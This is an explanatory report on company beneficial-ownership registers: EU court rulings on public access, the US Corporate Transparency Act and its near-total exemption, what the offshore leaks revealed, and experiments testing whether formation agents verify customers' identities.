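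In 2022 the Court removed the EU's requirement that member states give the public access to beneficial ownership information. In 2026 it went further, holding that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, prevents a country from publishing a list of all shareholders even when its own parliament has chosen to. The case now returns to Latvia's constitutional court, but the interpretation also binds courts in other member states. Estonia, Lithuania and Finland also give the public access to shareholder lists, according to the Financial Transparency Coalition, while Sweden leaves out holdings below 500 shares. A country might try publishing only large shareholders, since the 2026 judgment concerned full lists. The 2022 ruling makes that risky, because the beneficial owners it protected mostly had large holdings.

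### Is owning a company a private matter?

The Court is concerned about what strangers can do with the information. A list of someone's shareholdings can show roughly how wealthy they are, which industries they invest in and which businesses they own, and fraudsters and kidnappers can read it as easily as journalists can. Once somebody has copied the data, removing it from the official website does not delete the copies. COBALT, the shareholders' law firm, quotes the judges' conclusion that defending oneself against abuse then becomes "increasingly difficult, or even illusory". The firm also points out that several public databases in Latvia had recently suffered cyberattacks and large leaks of personal data.

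Another argument against public access is that it is unfair to most people on a shareholder list, who have done nothing wrong and control nothing. The seventeen Latvians, for example, were minority investors. The state can let the police, tax offices and banks see shareholders' details without showing them to everyone. The Court does not require proof that anyone has suffered inconvenience, because privacy rights would offer little protection if people first had to prove harm from publication that was already hard to undo.

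Transparency groups reply that a company is not part of anyone's private life. A public authority grants its founders a legal person that can own property, sue and leave its creditors unpaid without putting the founders' own savings at risk. Knobel argues that people who accept these privileges from society are obliged to disclose their names in return. On this view, the Court was wrong to treat entries in a company register like private financial records.

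Knobel also questions how much the lists reveal. A stake in an obscure unlisted company is a poor guide to a person's wealth, and several countries, including Latvia, Britain, Ecuador and New Zealand, have published shareholder information online for decades without evidence of misuse. This is a serious objection to a judgment that relies on potential harm, but it is not conclusive. Victims of fraud rarely learn where the fraudster found their names, and a register that does not record its readers cannot help them find out. The Court did not ask for evidence on either side. Knobel also finds it inconsistent that EU company law still makes public the names of the founding shareholders who sign a company's incorporation documents, while people who buy shares later can stay private.

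The strongest practical argument for openness is that it helps investigators verify who owns a company. To confirm that the declared beneficial owner is the real one, an investigator needs to know who holds the shares at every level of the ownership chain. Foreign authorities often have to work this out themselves, and small holdings matter when an owner has split a large one among nominees. Journalists have used open registers to find things the authorities had not. The European Federation of Journalists says in *EU Court of Justice decision to “invalidate” transparency in beneficial ownership* that these registers played a major part in OpenLux, an investigation of Luxembourg's financial industry.

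The Financial Transparency Coalition adds that, besides detecting money laundering, people use shareholder lists to monitor politicians' investments and look for insider trading and cartels. The Court weighed only the three aims that Latvia put forward, so a government that published some of this data to expose conflicts of interest could at least make a new argument.

The Court's compromise spares many people from exposure, and it preserves most of the public benefit of open registers as long as the journalists and campaigners who used them can still get in. Without that access, the compromise also protects hidden owners.

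The same dispute would arise over any register that linked people to their AI agents, and the Court's concern about profiles would make an even stronger case for privacy there. A shareholder list shows where someone has invested, while a public list of the accounts that a person's agents use could reveal what the person buys, reads and plans. Such a register would probably have to be closed to the general public from the start.

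### What legitimate interest means in practice

The 2022 judgment recognised that the press and civil society have a legitimate interest, as Transparency International EU's *EU Court of Justice delivers blow to beneficial ownership transparency* stressed at the time. The 2024 directive lists who has such an interest. The list covers journalists, campaign groups and academics whose work is connected with preventing money laundering. It also covers people about to do business with a company who want to be sure it has no link to money laundering, and various public and foreign authorities. Others can apply case by case.

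An applicant has to satisfy the body that runs the register, which normally has 12 working days to reply. Approval lasts three years, and registers in other member states must recognise it. An approved applicant can see the beneficial owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality and country of residence, and the nature and extent of the interest. Journalists and campaign groups can also see earlier owners and a description of the ownership structure. An owner may ask who has looked at the entry, but the register must not identify journalists or campaigners, because that could alert the person they are investigating.

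These rules are more generous than those of 2015, but their effect depends on how officials apply them. Knobel gives the example of Argentina, where shareholder information had always been public. When a former vice president came under investigation for corruption, the registry began to demand a legitimate interest and decided that the journalists and legislators looking into the case did not have one, so they had to go to court. Knobel also cites a 2025 finding by Transparency International that legitimate-interest access was not working properly in most EU member states. The Court gives little weight to such difficulties. It accepted that Latvia's registry might be unable to judge every request, but held that this did not make open access strictly necessary.

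The 2025 finding predates 10 July 2026, the deadline for member states to put the new access rules into national law. They have until 10 July 2027 to do the same with most of the rest of the directive, when the regulation's common definition of a beneficial owner also starts to apply. From that date, companies will have 28 days to report each change of owner.

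## Why did the United States create an ownership register and then exempt its own companies?

While European courts were restricting who could read ownership registers, the United States built one that was closed to the public. Congress passed the law creating it in 2021, and companies began filing in 2024. In 2025 the Treasury exempted almost every company that was supposed to file, though the law remains in force.

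### What a founder tells the state

American companies are formed under state law. A founder files a short document with the secretary of state or a similar office, typically giving the company's name and its registered agent, the person or firm that accepts legal papers for it. Before the 2021 law, founders generally did not have to disclose who owned the company, according to the government's Supreme Court filing, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, McArthur and colleagues, 2026). Foreign companies that registered to do business in a state did not have to disclose their owners either. Few states have changed this since.

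An investigator with only a company's name could therefore find out who received its legal papers but not who controlled it. A 2016 Treasury rule filled part of the gap by requiring banks to ask corporate customers for their beneficial owners when opening an account. Even so, Congress found that criminals were layering companies "much like Russian nesting 'Matryoshka' dolls".

### The register as first applied

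The Corporate Transparency Act became law on 1 January 2021, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the defence bill that contained it, according to *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Act required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury and left the detailed rules to the Treasury. The Treasury delegated this to its anti-money-laundering bureau, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), whose rule took effect on 1 January 2024.

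The rule covered corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities created by filing a document with a state, as well as foreign companies registered to do business in one. It applied to about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. It did not cover most trusts, because they need no state filing. The Act also exempted 23 kinds of entity, including banks, listed companies, and firms with more than 20 full-time American employees and over $5 million in annual sales. Most of the remaining companies were small businesses. This was hard to avoid, because a shell company has no staff or sales and so looks like a very small business on paper.

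Each company had to report its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least a quarter of it or had substantial control over it. For each owner, it had to give a name, date of birth, address and identity document number, along with an image of the document. Companies formed from 2024 onwards also had to name the "company applicant", the person who filed the formation papers or directed the filing. The applicant is often a lawyer or formation agent, whom investigators could question even if the owner's name was false. Companies formed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to file, those formed during 2024 had 90 days, and later ones had 30. Every company also had to report changes.

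Anyone who wilfully failed to report, or reported false information, risked a civil penalty of up to $500 a day and up to two years in prison. The public had no access to the data. The Treasury could share it with law enforcement agencies in specified circumstances, some of which required a court's permission, and with foreign agencies under treaties and similar agreements. Banks were also due to get access so that they could check their customers. Congress had avoided the public access that the European court found unlawful in 2022, but the Act was still challenged on privacy grounds.

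### The constitutional challenges

The first big challenge came from the National Small Business Association and its member Isaac Winkles, who had formed several companies in Alabama. They argued that Congress had no power to pass the Act, and that making owners identify themselves was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. In 2024 a federal judge in Alabama agreed with the first argument. Congress may regulate commerce between states, but the judge considered forming a company a local act that is not yet commerce, because the company may never trade. The order protected only the plaintiffs.

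On 3 December 2024, four weeks before the main filing deadline, a Texas court blocked the Act nationwide in *Texas Top Cop Shop*, so companies no longer had to file. A second Texas court issued a similar order in January 2025. The Supreme Court suspended the first order on 23 January, and the second court suspended its own on 18 February. FinCEN then reinstated the filing requirement with a new deadline of 21 March.

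The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reversed the Alabama decision on 16 December 2025. The court held that the Act "facially regulates economic activity", according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025). Companies are active in commerce, and Congress could reasonably conclude that anonymous shell companies, taken together, substantially affect it. Judge Andrew Brasher, a Trump appointee, wrote the opinion, according to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit upholds Corporate Transparency Act*.

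On privacy, the judges relied on a 1974 Supreme Court decision that let the government require banks to report large cash transactions, including the customer's name, address and social security number. They held that an ownership report was no more detailed. The comparison is fair on the amount of detail but weaker on who is covered, because the 1974 rule applied to people making unusual transactions, while the Act applied to people who had merely formed a company.

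No other appeals court has ruled on whether the Act is constitutional. Leddy's *Corporate Transparency Act challenges still pending as SCOTUS term wraps up* reports that the Fifth Circuit put the Texas case on hold until the Treasury finished its rules. A case in the Fourth Circuit was also pending in summer 2026. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the Alabama and Texas cases on 5 October 2026. This refusal does not decide whether the Act is valid, so the Eleventh Circuit's judgment stands but binds courts only in its three states.

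### How the Treasury undid it

The Treasury had stopped applying the Act to American companies before the Eleventh Circuit upheld it. On 2 March 2025, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against those companies or against US citizens, and on 26 March it published an interim rule exempting all companies formed in the United States.

The Treasury could exempt domestic companies without going back to Congress because the Act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt "any entity or class of entities" after finding that their reports "would not serve the public interest" and "would not be highly useful" in fighting financial crime. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing, and both did, according to FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), which sets out the interim rule. FinCEN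 invited comments only after the rule took effect, arguing that companies would otherwise have had to meet the 21 March deadline unnecessarily.

The Treasury's final rule, announced on 11 August 2026 and in effect from 14 August, made the exemption permanent. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state must still report, and they report only owners and applicants who are not US persons. A foreign company whose owners are all US persons still files a report about itself but names no owners. FinCEN estimated in the interim rule that about 20,000 foreign companies had yet to file. According to Sauer and colleagues, its estimate for the first year under the final rule is about 28,000, fewer than one in a thousand of the original 32 million.

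FinCEN will also delete information already reported about anyone it reasonably believes is a US person, for example because the entry is linked to a US passport or driving licence, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Bisanz and colleagues add that FinCEN plans to go through the database only once, and that this will not cover filings made after 10 February 2027.

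The remaining reporting duty depends on where a company was formed, so it is easy to avoid. Suppose Mary lives abroad and wants to do business in Florida. If she registers her existing foreign company there, it must report her to FinCEN. If she forms a new company in Florida instead, nobody has to report her.

FinCEN defended treating foreign companies differently by arguing that they present "heightened national security and illicit finance risks". It pointed out that most of the shell company cases in the 2018 study by FATF and the Egmont Group involved a company in a foreign jurisdiction. But that study drew on cases from many countries, and a Delaware company is foreign to an investigator in France. The finding supports monitoring companies that operate across borders, including American companies with owners abroad.

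### Did the burden justify the exemption?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the final rule eliminated a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners" without compromising national security. FinCEN had estimated that filing would cost companies $21.7 billion in labour in the first year, and that initial reports and updates together would average about $9 billion a year over five years. Across 32 million companies, that is about $280 each per year. FinCEN expected a company with a simple structure to spend 90 minutes on its first report, including 40 minutes reading the form and working out what it required, and a company with a complex structure to spend nearly 11 hours.

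These are real costs for people who have done nothing wrong, and the lawsuits added to them by making the deadline unpredictable. Some of the claimed savings are less convincing. The National Federation of Independent Business, a lobby group, said that the final rule would save small businesses more than $128 billion, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. At FinCEN's figure of $9 billion a year, saving that much would take about 14 years. FinCEN also acknowledged that a company may need to collect the same information to open a bank account, in which case the exemption does not save the cost of collecting it.

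The exemption also cannot recover what companies have already spent. FinCEN estimated that by the end of 2024 they had borne roughly $9 billion, or about 40 per cent of the first year's costs. Most of that went on records that the Treasury now intends to delete.

The benefits are harder to quantify. FinCEN conceded that it had not done the quantitative analysis needed to estimate the value of the lost reports, and called its earlier estimates "partially speculative". It also acknowledged that the Treasury had identified the lack of timely ownership information as a key weakness in American defences against money laundering in its 2022 risk assessments. The Treasury mainly argued that most small businesses are legitimate. That was also true when Congress passed the Act, and it does not show that the reports would be of little use for finding those that are not.

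Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn both rules. They argue that FinCEN exempted 99.9 per cent of businesses from a law meant to cover them, skipped required steps, gave no reasonable explanation, and did not properly consult the two officials whose agreement the Act requires (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule*, 2026). Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, called the exemption "a green light to all sorts of criminals" (Nguyen, *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*, 2026).

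The outcome is hard to predict. The words "any entity or class of entities" set no upper limit on an exemption, which favours the Treasury. But a court may doubt that the Act in which Congress created a national register also allowed an official to empty it. FinCEN's admission that it had not measured the benefits should help the states, because agencies must give reasons for reversing a policy.

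The states also argue that the deletion would breach federal record-keeping rules and could destroy evidence of unsolved crimes. They have asked the court to stop it while the case continues. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun.

Other states take the opposite side. Half of them told the Supreme Court that companies are "creatures of state law" and that the Act intrudes on a matter for the states. If so, the states could close the gap themselves by asking for the owner's name on their formation papers. A state that did this alone might lose business to others, since founders can incorporate in any state.

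### What banks still ask

Banks must still identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts, and the Treasury relied on this duty to justify the exemption. But a February 2026 order from FinCEN lightened it. Banks previously had to repeat the checks for each new account. They may now limit them to a customer's first account, cases where they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information, and cases where their own risk procedures call for them. The Act also requires FinCEN to revise the underlying rule to fit with the register, so the duty may change again.

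Bank files are a poor substitute for a register. A company that holds only a building or a self-custodied crypto wallet, whose keys the user keeps, may never open an account at an American bank. If it does have an account, investigators have to find the right bank and then obtain its file, and they cannot search all banks at once for every company that one person owns. Banks have also lost a source for checking what customers tell them. *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (Randall, 2026) describes widening gaps in the data that financial advisers need for checking clients. FATF's test for an alternative to a register is whether it gives authorities efficient access, and it would be difficult to show that scattered bank files meet it.

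### A statute that depends on its rules

Congress has not repealed or amended the Act, and no appeals court has struck it down. The agency that set up the register removed nearly every company from it by changing its own rules. A later administration could reverse the exemption in the same way, so the National Small Business Association kept asking the Supreme Court to strike down the Act even though it no longer applied to the association's members. The states supporting the association warned that the Act could "spring back to life".

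However, if the rule were restored after FinCEN deletes the American entries, millions of companies would have to file again, and nobody could recover the names of people who had sold or dissolved their companies in the meantime.

Congress could have made the register more durable by writing the full reporting duty into the Act, restricting exemptions to narrow classes, and forbidding the agency to destroy records without congressional consent. But that would have left less freedom to correct mistakes, such as a filing duty that proved useless for some kinds of company. This problem would be more acute for a register of AI agents, because the technology changes so quickly that legislators would probably leave many definitions to an agency. The agency could then use that discretion to exempt most of the AI agents the register was meant to cover.

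## What did the leaks of offshore records show?

The American register was closed to the public, so outsiders could not judge how well it identified hidden owners. Much of the public evidence about hidden ownership comes from formation agents' private files that were leaked to journalists. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) organised the reporting on the three best-known leaks. For a fourth investigation, OpenLux, reporters copied Luxembourg's public ownership register instead of relying on a leak. The figures below come from ICIJ (2016), from ICIJ's *Pandora Papers*, and from OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters that worked on OpenLux.

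| Investigation | Published | Source of the records | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama Papers | April 2016 | Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm | 11.5 million records on 214,488 companies and other entities |
| Paradise Papers | 2017 | Appleby, an offshore law firm; Asiaciti Trust, a Singapore firm; company registries in 19 jurisdictions | More than 13.4 million files |
| OpenLux | February 2021 | Luxembourg's company and ownership registers | 3.3 million records on 260,000 companies |
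| Pandora Papers | October 2021 | 14 offshore service firms | More than 11.9 million records, naming the owners of over 27,000 companies |

### What the formation agents knew

The Panama Papers showed that a formation agent may not know who owns the companies it sells. Mossack Fonseca got its business through more than 14,000 banks, law firms and other intermediaries, which it regarded as its clients. In 2015 its own auditors found that it knew the real owners of 204 of the 14,086 companies it had incorporated in Seychelles.

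Mossack Fonseca did only slightly better elsewhere. ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm's Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients* draws on a second leak, of files from 2016 and 2017. Two months after discovering that somebody had copied its data, the firm still could not identify the owners of nearly 28,000 active companies, which made up more than 70 per cent of its 28,500 in the British Virgin Islands (BVI) and 75 per cent of its 10,500 in Panama. Staff wrote to the intermediaries for the owners' names, and a Swiss adviser who acted for 80 companies replied that the client had disappeared.

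The banks and lawyers who usually ordered the companies may have known many of these owners, but Mossack Fonseca's own files would have led investigators only to those intermediaries.

The Paradise Papers suggested that access to company records was a problem. Some came from government company registries in 19 secrecy jurisdictions, so officials already held information that reporters obtained only through a leak.

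The Pandora Papers showed how easily owners can change agents. After the Panama Papers leak ruined Mossack Fonseca, more than 500 of its BVI client companies moved to other agents there whose files later leaked too. At least 113 of its Panamanian client companies moved to a rival law firm, Alemán, Cordero, Galindo & Lee (Alcogal). ICIJ also read 109 suspicious activity reports that Alcogal had sent to the authorities. Alcogal wrote 87 of them only after officials or journalists had publicly linked the client to alleged wrongdoing.

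The Pandora Papers also named more than 29,000 beneficial owners, over twice as many as the Panama Papers. One reason is a 2017 BVI law that requires agents to report the real owners of companies to a government system closed to the public. Many of the names came from reports that agents had prepared for this system. The two leaks cover different firms, so comparing them does not isolate the law's effect, but the law evidently made some agents record names that reporters could later find.

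### From a château to its owner

ICIJ's *Czech Prime Minister secretly bought lavish French Riviera estate using offshore companies* traces Château Bigaud, a villa with 9.4 acres of land in Mougins, near Cannes, through an ownership chain set up in 2009.

The French land registry named the buyer as SCP Bigaud, a company in Monaco. SCP Bigaud belonged to Boyne Holding LLC, a company formed in Washington, D.C. The public record there named Boyne's owner as a Czech lawyer, so a search of official records that stopped there would have identified the wrong owner. The lawyer worked for businesses controlled by Andrej Babiš, a Czech billionaire who later became prime minister. Leaked client files from Alcogal, which had set up Boyne, showed that Babiš owned the company when it was formed. The files gave his occupation only as "director of company".

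Babiš put 15 million euros, about $22 million, into Blakey Finance, a company Alcogal had formed for him in the BVI. Blakey lent the money to Boyne, which passed it on to SCP Bigaud to buy the château and 15 other properties. OCCRP's *Anti-Graft Czech Prime Minister Used Offshores to Disguise Funds for French Chateau* (2021) explains that BVI secrecy hid the fact that Babiš was in effect lending to himself. The loan was due in 2019, but by then both lender and borrower had closed. VSquare, another investigative outlet, reports that it is unclear whether anyone ever repaid it.

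Neither the BVI nor the United States had an ownership register that would have listed him. Blakey closed in 2015, two years before the BVI law. Boyne closed in 2018, six years before the American register opened, and a company like it would now be exempt. Once he entered government, he did not list his shares in these companies in his Czech asset declarations, though experts consulted by ICIJ said he should have.

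Official files contained some clues. A French mortgage document described Babiš as SCP Bigaud's manager, which might have led a persistent investigator to him without proving that he owned it. In 2018 one of his companies, SynBiol, listed SCP Bigaud as a subsidiary in its published accounts. By 2021 the current owner could therefore be traced through public records, but the leak showed who had been behind the purchase in 2009.

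The purpose of the arrangement is disputed. Financial crime experts told OCCRP the loans looked like money laundering, while experts consulted by ICIJ said the structure could have reduced tax on a later sale. The lawyer told ICIJ that the companies had followed the law on their advisers' recommendations. Babiš, who is prime minister again, denies wrongdoing. French financial prosecutors said in November they still hoped to decide by the end of the year whether to prosecute him, according to Novinky's *Francouzi chtějí o stíhání Babiše rozhodnout do konce roku* (2026).

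Alcogal had known the owner's name since 2009. In 2012 its staff recorded a "high risk" that his company was engaged in money laundering or terrorist financing but kept him as a client. They did not report him to the BVI authorities until July 2016, when he was already under investigation in Europe, and they dropped him the same day.

### Did a third of Luxembourg's companies name false owners?

OpenLux was the first of these collaborations to use public data instead of a leak, according to U4. Visitors to the website of Luxembourg's ownership register could search by company but not by person, so they could not look up which companies a suspect owned. The French newspaper *Le Monde* copied the whole register, and OCCRP made it searchable by name. Reporters would struggle to repeat this now that Luxembourg has ended general public access.

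The investigation's best-known finding has been distorted in retelling. The original investigation, OCCRP's *Shedding Light on Big Secrets in Tiny Luxembourg* (2021), reported that almost a third of companies on the register listed administrators in place of owners. These entries used the senior-manager fallback, and the register displayed a message beside them explaining that no owner could be identified. Such an entry may conceal an owner, but it does not list a fictitious one. Tax Justice Network's press release *EU court returns EU to dark ages of dirty money* nevertheless states that nearly a third of companies "listed fictitious beneficial owners", though a note at the end explains that these were company administrators.

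There was also a dispute over how many companies had named anyone. *Le Monde* calculated that only 52 per cent had reported a real owner, and the government replied that the correct figure was about 88 per cent. Both can be roughly right, because they measured different things. Luxembourg government's *Le registre des bénéficiaires effectifs* (2021) gives the position at the end of 2020, when 114,146 of the 129,374 entities with a duty to file had done so. That is the 88 per cent. But only 63.71 per cent of those filings named a beneficial owner, and 36.22 per cent named senior managers. Of all the entities that had to file, then,

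0.8823 × 0.6371 ≈ 56 per cent named an owner,

0.8823 × 0.3622 ≈ 32 per cent named only managers,

and the remaining 12 per cent, about 15,000 entities, had filed nothing.

Most of the companies that listed no owner were acting lawfully. OCCRP counted about 40,000 that had no owner above the threshold and 26,000 that were breaking the law. The government counted only 15,000 in breach, perhaps because the two counts were made at different times. Transparency International EU's *OpenLux demonstrates the value of open beneficial ownership registers* attributes most of the missing names to the definition of a beneficial owner. That definition works badly in Luxembourg because the country has so many investment funds, whose investors rarely hold as much as a quarter each.

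Reporters found only dozens of false entries, which named children, dead people or obvious proxies. The true number is probably higher, since reporters found these while looking for stories and did not check a random sample. The registry was poorly equipped to find the rest. It had 59 employees, and the Luxembourg government's *FAQ* (2021) explains that they compared each entry with the supporting documents submitted with it, which would not expose a nominee. OCCRP knew of only one company that had been punished for failing to declare its owner, with a fine of 2,500 euros.

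A plausible entry can also leave the owner in doubt. The register listed three Saudis as the beneficial owners of the company that holds Château Louis XIV, a $300 million house outside Paris. Press reports had identified the real owner as the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. OCCRP describes the three as close to him. The register alone could not show which account was correct.

### What leaks cannot show

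The leaks are not a random sample of offshore companies. The 14 firms in the Pandora Papers included six of at least 101 registered agents in the BVI, and ICIJ thinks it probably had only a small fraction of the industry's data worldwide. The mix of clients depends on whose files leaked. Russians were the largest nationality in the Pandora Papers, partly because some of the firms were in places where Russians do business, such as Cyprus. The Paradise Papers contained more multinational companies because Appleby had a large corporate practice. The leaks therefore don't show what share of offshore companies belong to Russians, politicians or criminals. They also don't show how often formation agents break the rules, which would take a systematic test to measure.

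Many of the people in the files had done nothing unlawful. The Pandora Papers include doctors and small business owners whom the reporters chose not to write about. The actor Jackie Chan had at least six companies through Mossack Fonseca, but ICIJ found no evidence that he used them improperly. Some names appeared only in news articles that a firm had saved while checking a client's background.

The files could also be wrong. After the Panama Papers appeared, a banker complained to Mossack Fonseca that somebody had put his name on company documents without his consent. The firm regularly backdated documents, and in 2007 its staff discussed charging $8.75 for each month a document was backdated. When a nominee director of 30 of its companies pleaded guilty to helping fraudsters launder money, the firm told its offices to replace him and date the change as much as ten years earlier. An investigator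 who relied on those dates could have questioned the wrong director. The firm called backdating an accepted practice in its industry and denied using it to hide unlawful acts.

Even an accurate file may lead only to another nominee. One set of records in the Panama Papers shows the rights to a $200 million loan passing through several companies in a day and changing hands twice for $1. The rights ended up with a Panamanian company that Sergei Roldugin, a cellist and old friend of Vladimir Putin, controlled on paper. The records do not establish whether he was acting for somebody else.

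The best-hidden owners are the least likely to appear in a leak. Reporters could trace Château Bigaud because an employee of a law firm had written down the real client's name and the firm had kept the file. Mossack Fonseca had no such name on file for most of its companies in Seychelles. The equivalent file for an AI agent, if there is one, must be with whoever supplies the agent or the accounts it uses. That supplier may know the real client or only the intermediary who placed the order.

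## Do ownership rules make hidden owners easier to find?

Researchers have posed as customers to measure how often formation agents and banks check customers' identities. Others have studied what happened to property purchases after governments began asking for owners' names.

Claims that an ownership rule "works" often merge three outcomes: whether companies file a name, whether the name is true, and whether investigators use it. A country can do well on the first and badly on either of the others. Suppose a new law requires Mary's company to report its beneficial owner. The company may file the name of the clerk who holds the shares for her. Even if it files Mary's own name, the filing won't help catch anyone until an investigator uses it.

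### Posing as a customer

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe an experiment from around 2010 and 2011 in which their team sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 formation agents in 182 countries. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. They asked about the price and, in nearly every version of the email, which identity documents the agent needed. The researchers chose formation agents because they knew of only one company registry, Jersey's, that then recorded beneficial owners, so if the agent didn't ask for the owner's name, probably nobody would.

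Each agent received a randomly chosen version of the email. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Yemen or Palestine who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities, a combination that international guidance treated as a warning sign. Other versions mentioned FATF's rules, warned of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

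Agents who asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document were counted as complying fully, and those who asked for weaker proof as complying partly. Of the agents who replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, including 22 per cent who asked for none. One agent offered the customer in the terrorism version an anonymous company for an extra $25.

The researchers also calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 25 agents in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and only 8 in rich countries before one offered a company without any identity check. A later paper, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), put the figure for rich countries at about 10, still far lower than for tax havens. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered a company without identification. In the separate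 American part of the experiment, only 10 of 1,722 firms asked for certified documents.

Most of those American firms were not breaking the law, because the United States did not regulate formation agents. Tax havens had faced years of foreign pressure to regulate theirs. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, Zimmerman's summary of the research, concludes that agents comply most where governments regulate and audit them. This is plausible, but the rules were not randomly assigned to countries, so other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap in compliance.

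A good result in this test also does not mean the authorities could find a company's owner. Seychelles was among the eight places where no agent failed to ask for identification, yet Mossack Fonseca did not know who owned most of its companies there. In the experiment, customers wrote to agents directly, whereas Mossack Fonseca sold mostly through banks and lawyers. A hidden owner could avoid the stricter agents' questions by ordering through a professional.

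### How non-replies change the result

Agents did not reply to about half of the emails in the international sample and 77 per cent of those in the American sample. The results therefore depend on whether unanswered emails are counted. As a share of all emails, American agents offered a company without requiring identification 9 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for agents elsewhere. As a share of replies, they did so about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent elsewhere.

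The lower figures are fairer if agents ignored the emails out of suspicion, because their silence was then a kind of refusal. To test this, the researchers wrote again to the agents who had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers. More than 90 per cent ignored that email too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk.

In Findley and colleagues' international sample, incorporation agents ignored 45 per cent of the baseline emails but 58 per cent of those in the terrorism version. Because the emails were randomly assigned, caution probably explains most of that difference.

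| Version of the email | No reply | Asked for no identification, share of all emails | Asked for no identification, share of replies | Asked for certified documents, share of all emails | Asked for certified documents, share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 9% | 16% | 19% | 34% |
| Mentioned FATF's rules | 49% | 9% | 17% | 17% | 33% |
| Corruption | 54% | 9% | 19% | 15% | 33% |
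| Terrorism | 58% | 5% | 13% | 15% | 37% |
| Offered extra money | 50% | 6% | 12% | 14% | 28% |

The researchers were particularly worried that requests for certified documents fell from 19 to 15 per cent of all emails in the corruption version. Nearly all of this fall came from more agents not replying. Among those who did reply, the share asking for certified documents barely changed. FATF's rules expect agents to check risky customers more carefully, but there is little sign that they did, even though the corruption risk was obvious.

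Offering extra money may have made the agents who replied less careful, but with 191 replies, the difference could be due to chance. Comparisons among replies are also less reliable than comparisons among all emails, because agents who answer a suspicious customer may differ from those who answer an ordinary one.

Mentioning FATF's rules to company formation agents made little difference. In the American sample, falsely telling agents that the Internal Revenue Service enforced the rules cut the share offering a company without requiring identification from 11 to 8 per cent. The drop suggests that these agents pay more attention to an authority that might plausibly investigate them.

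The experiment in *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) measured offers rather than sales, because the team did not buy any companies. The paper reports that in an earlier study, one of the researchers followed up with 45 firms as far as the final step, and none changed its requirements. It also notes that the search could find only agents visible on the internet, who are probably more careful than those who avoid attention. The true figures may therefore be worse.

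### Did tighter law change behaviour?

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. In the decade since the first experiment, FATF had revised its standards, and Britain and the EU had introduced ownership registers. If the new rules had made formation agents more careful, more of them should have asked for identification.

Findley and colleagues found that agents did not become stricter about identification. The share of emails that received an offer without any identification requirement rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent, while the share that received a request for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The proportion of agents who didn't reply hardly changed, so it cannot account for the difference. Outright refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent, which may mean that some agents became more cautious about whom they served.

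Findley and colleagues say that the rise in offers without identification may be too small to matter. The two groups of agents also differed, because some firms had closed and the second search was more thorough. The safest conclusion is that ten years of new rules brought no visible improvement in what agents asked their customers.

However, the experiment could not have detected every improvement. The researchers counted an agent as non-compliant if the agent reported the owner's name to a public register without asking for a passport. More names may therefore have reached the authorities even though agents verified fewer of them.

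The same paper compares the experiments with a dataset on changes in the law, compiled by Haberly, Cobham and Gullo, that covers 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. The dataset records written rules on matters such as bank secrecy, bearer shares, customer checks and the registration of beneficial owners, but does not measure enforcement. In 2000, most large economies had stricter rules than the offshore centres, but by 2015 many offshore centres had overtaken them.

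Findley and colleagues compared each jurisdiction's legal score for 2010 with how well its agents complied in the first experiment. Agents complied better where the law was stricter, and differences in law accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in compliance (*r*² = 0.17). The relationship looks modest, though Findley and colleagues call it relatively strong, and it could be partly chance because the comparison covered only about 20 jurisdictions. The United States was the most important exception, as its agents complied far less than its laws would suggest.

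Tighter law may therefore have changed behaviour in some places before 2010, especially offshore, but there is no evidence that the later reforms did so. The legal data stop in 2015, so they cannot show whether the countries that tightened their rules most after that also improved most.

### Whose passport does the bank want?

For most purposes, customers need a bank account as well as a company, and banks face much heavier regulation than formation agents. Findley, Nielson and Sharman extended the test to about 5,000 banks and 7,000 firms that help companies open accounts (*Behavioral Institutionalism*, 2021).

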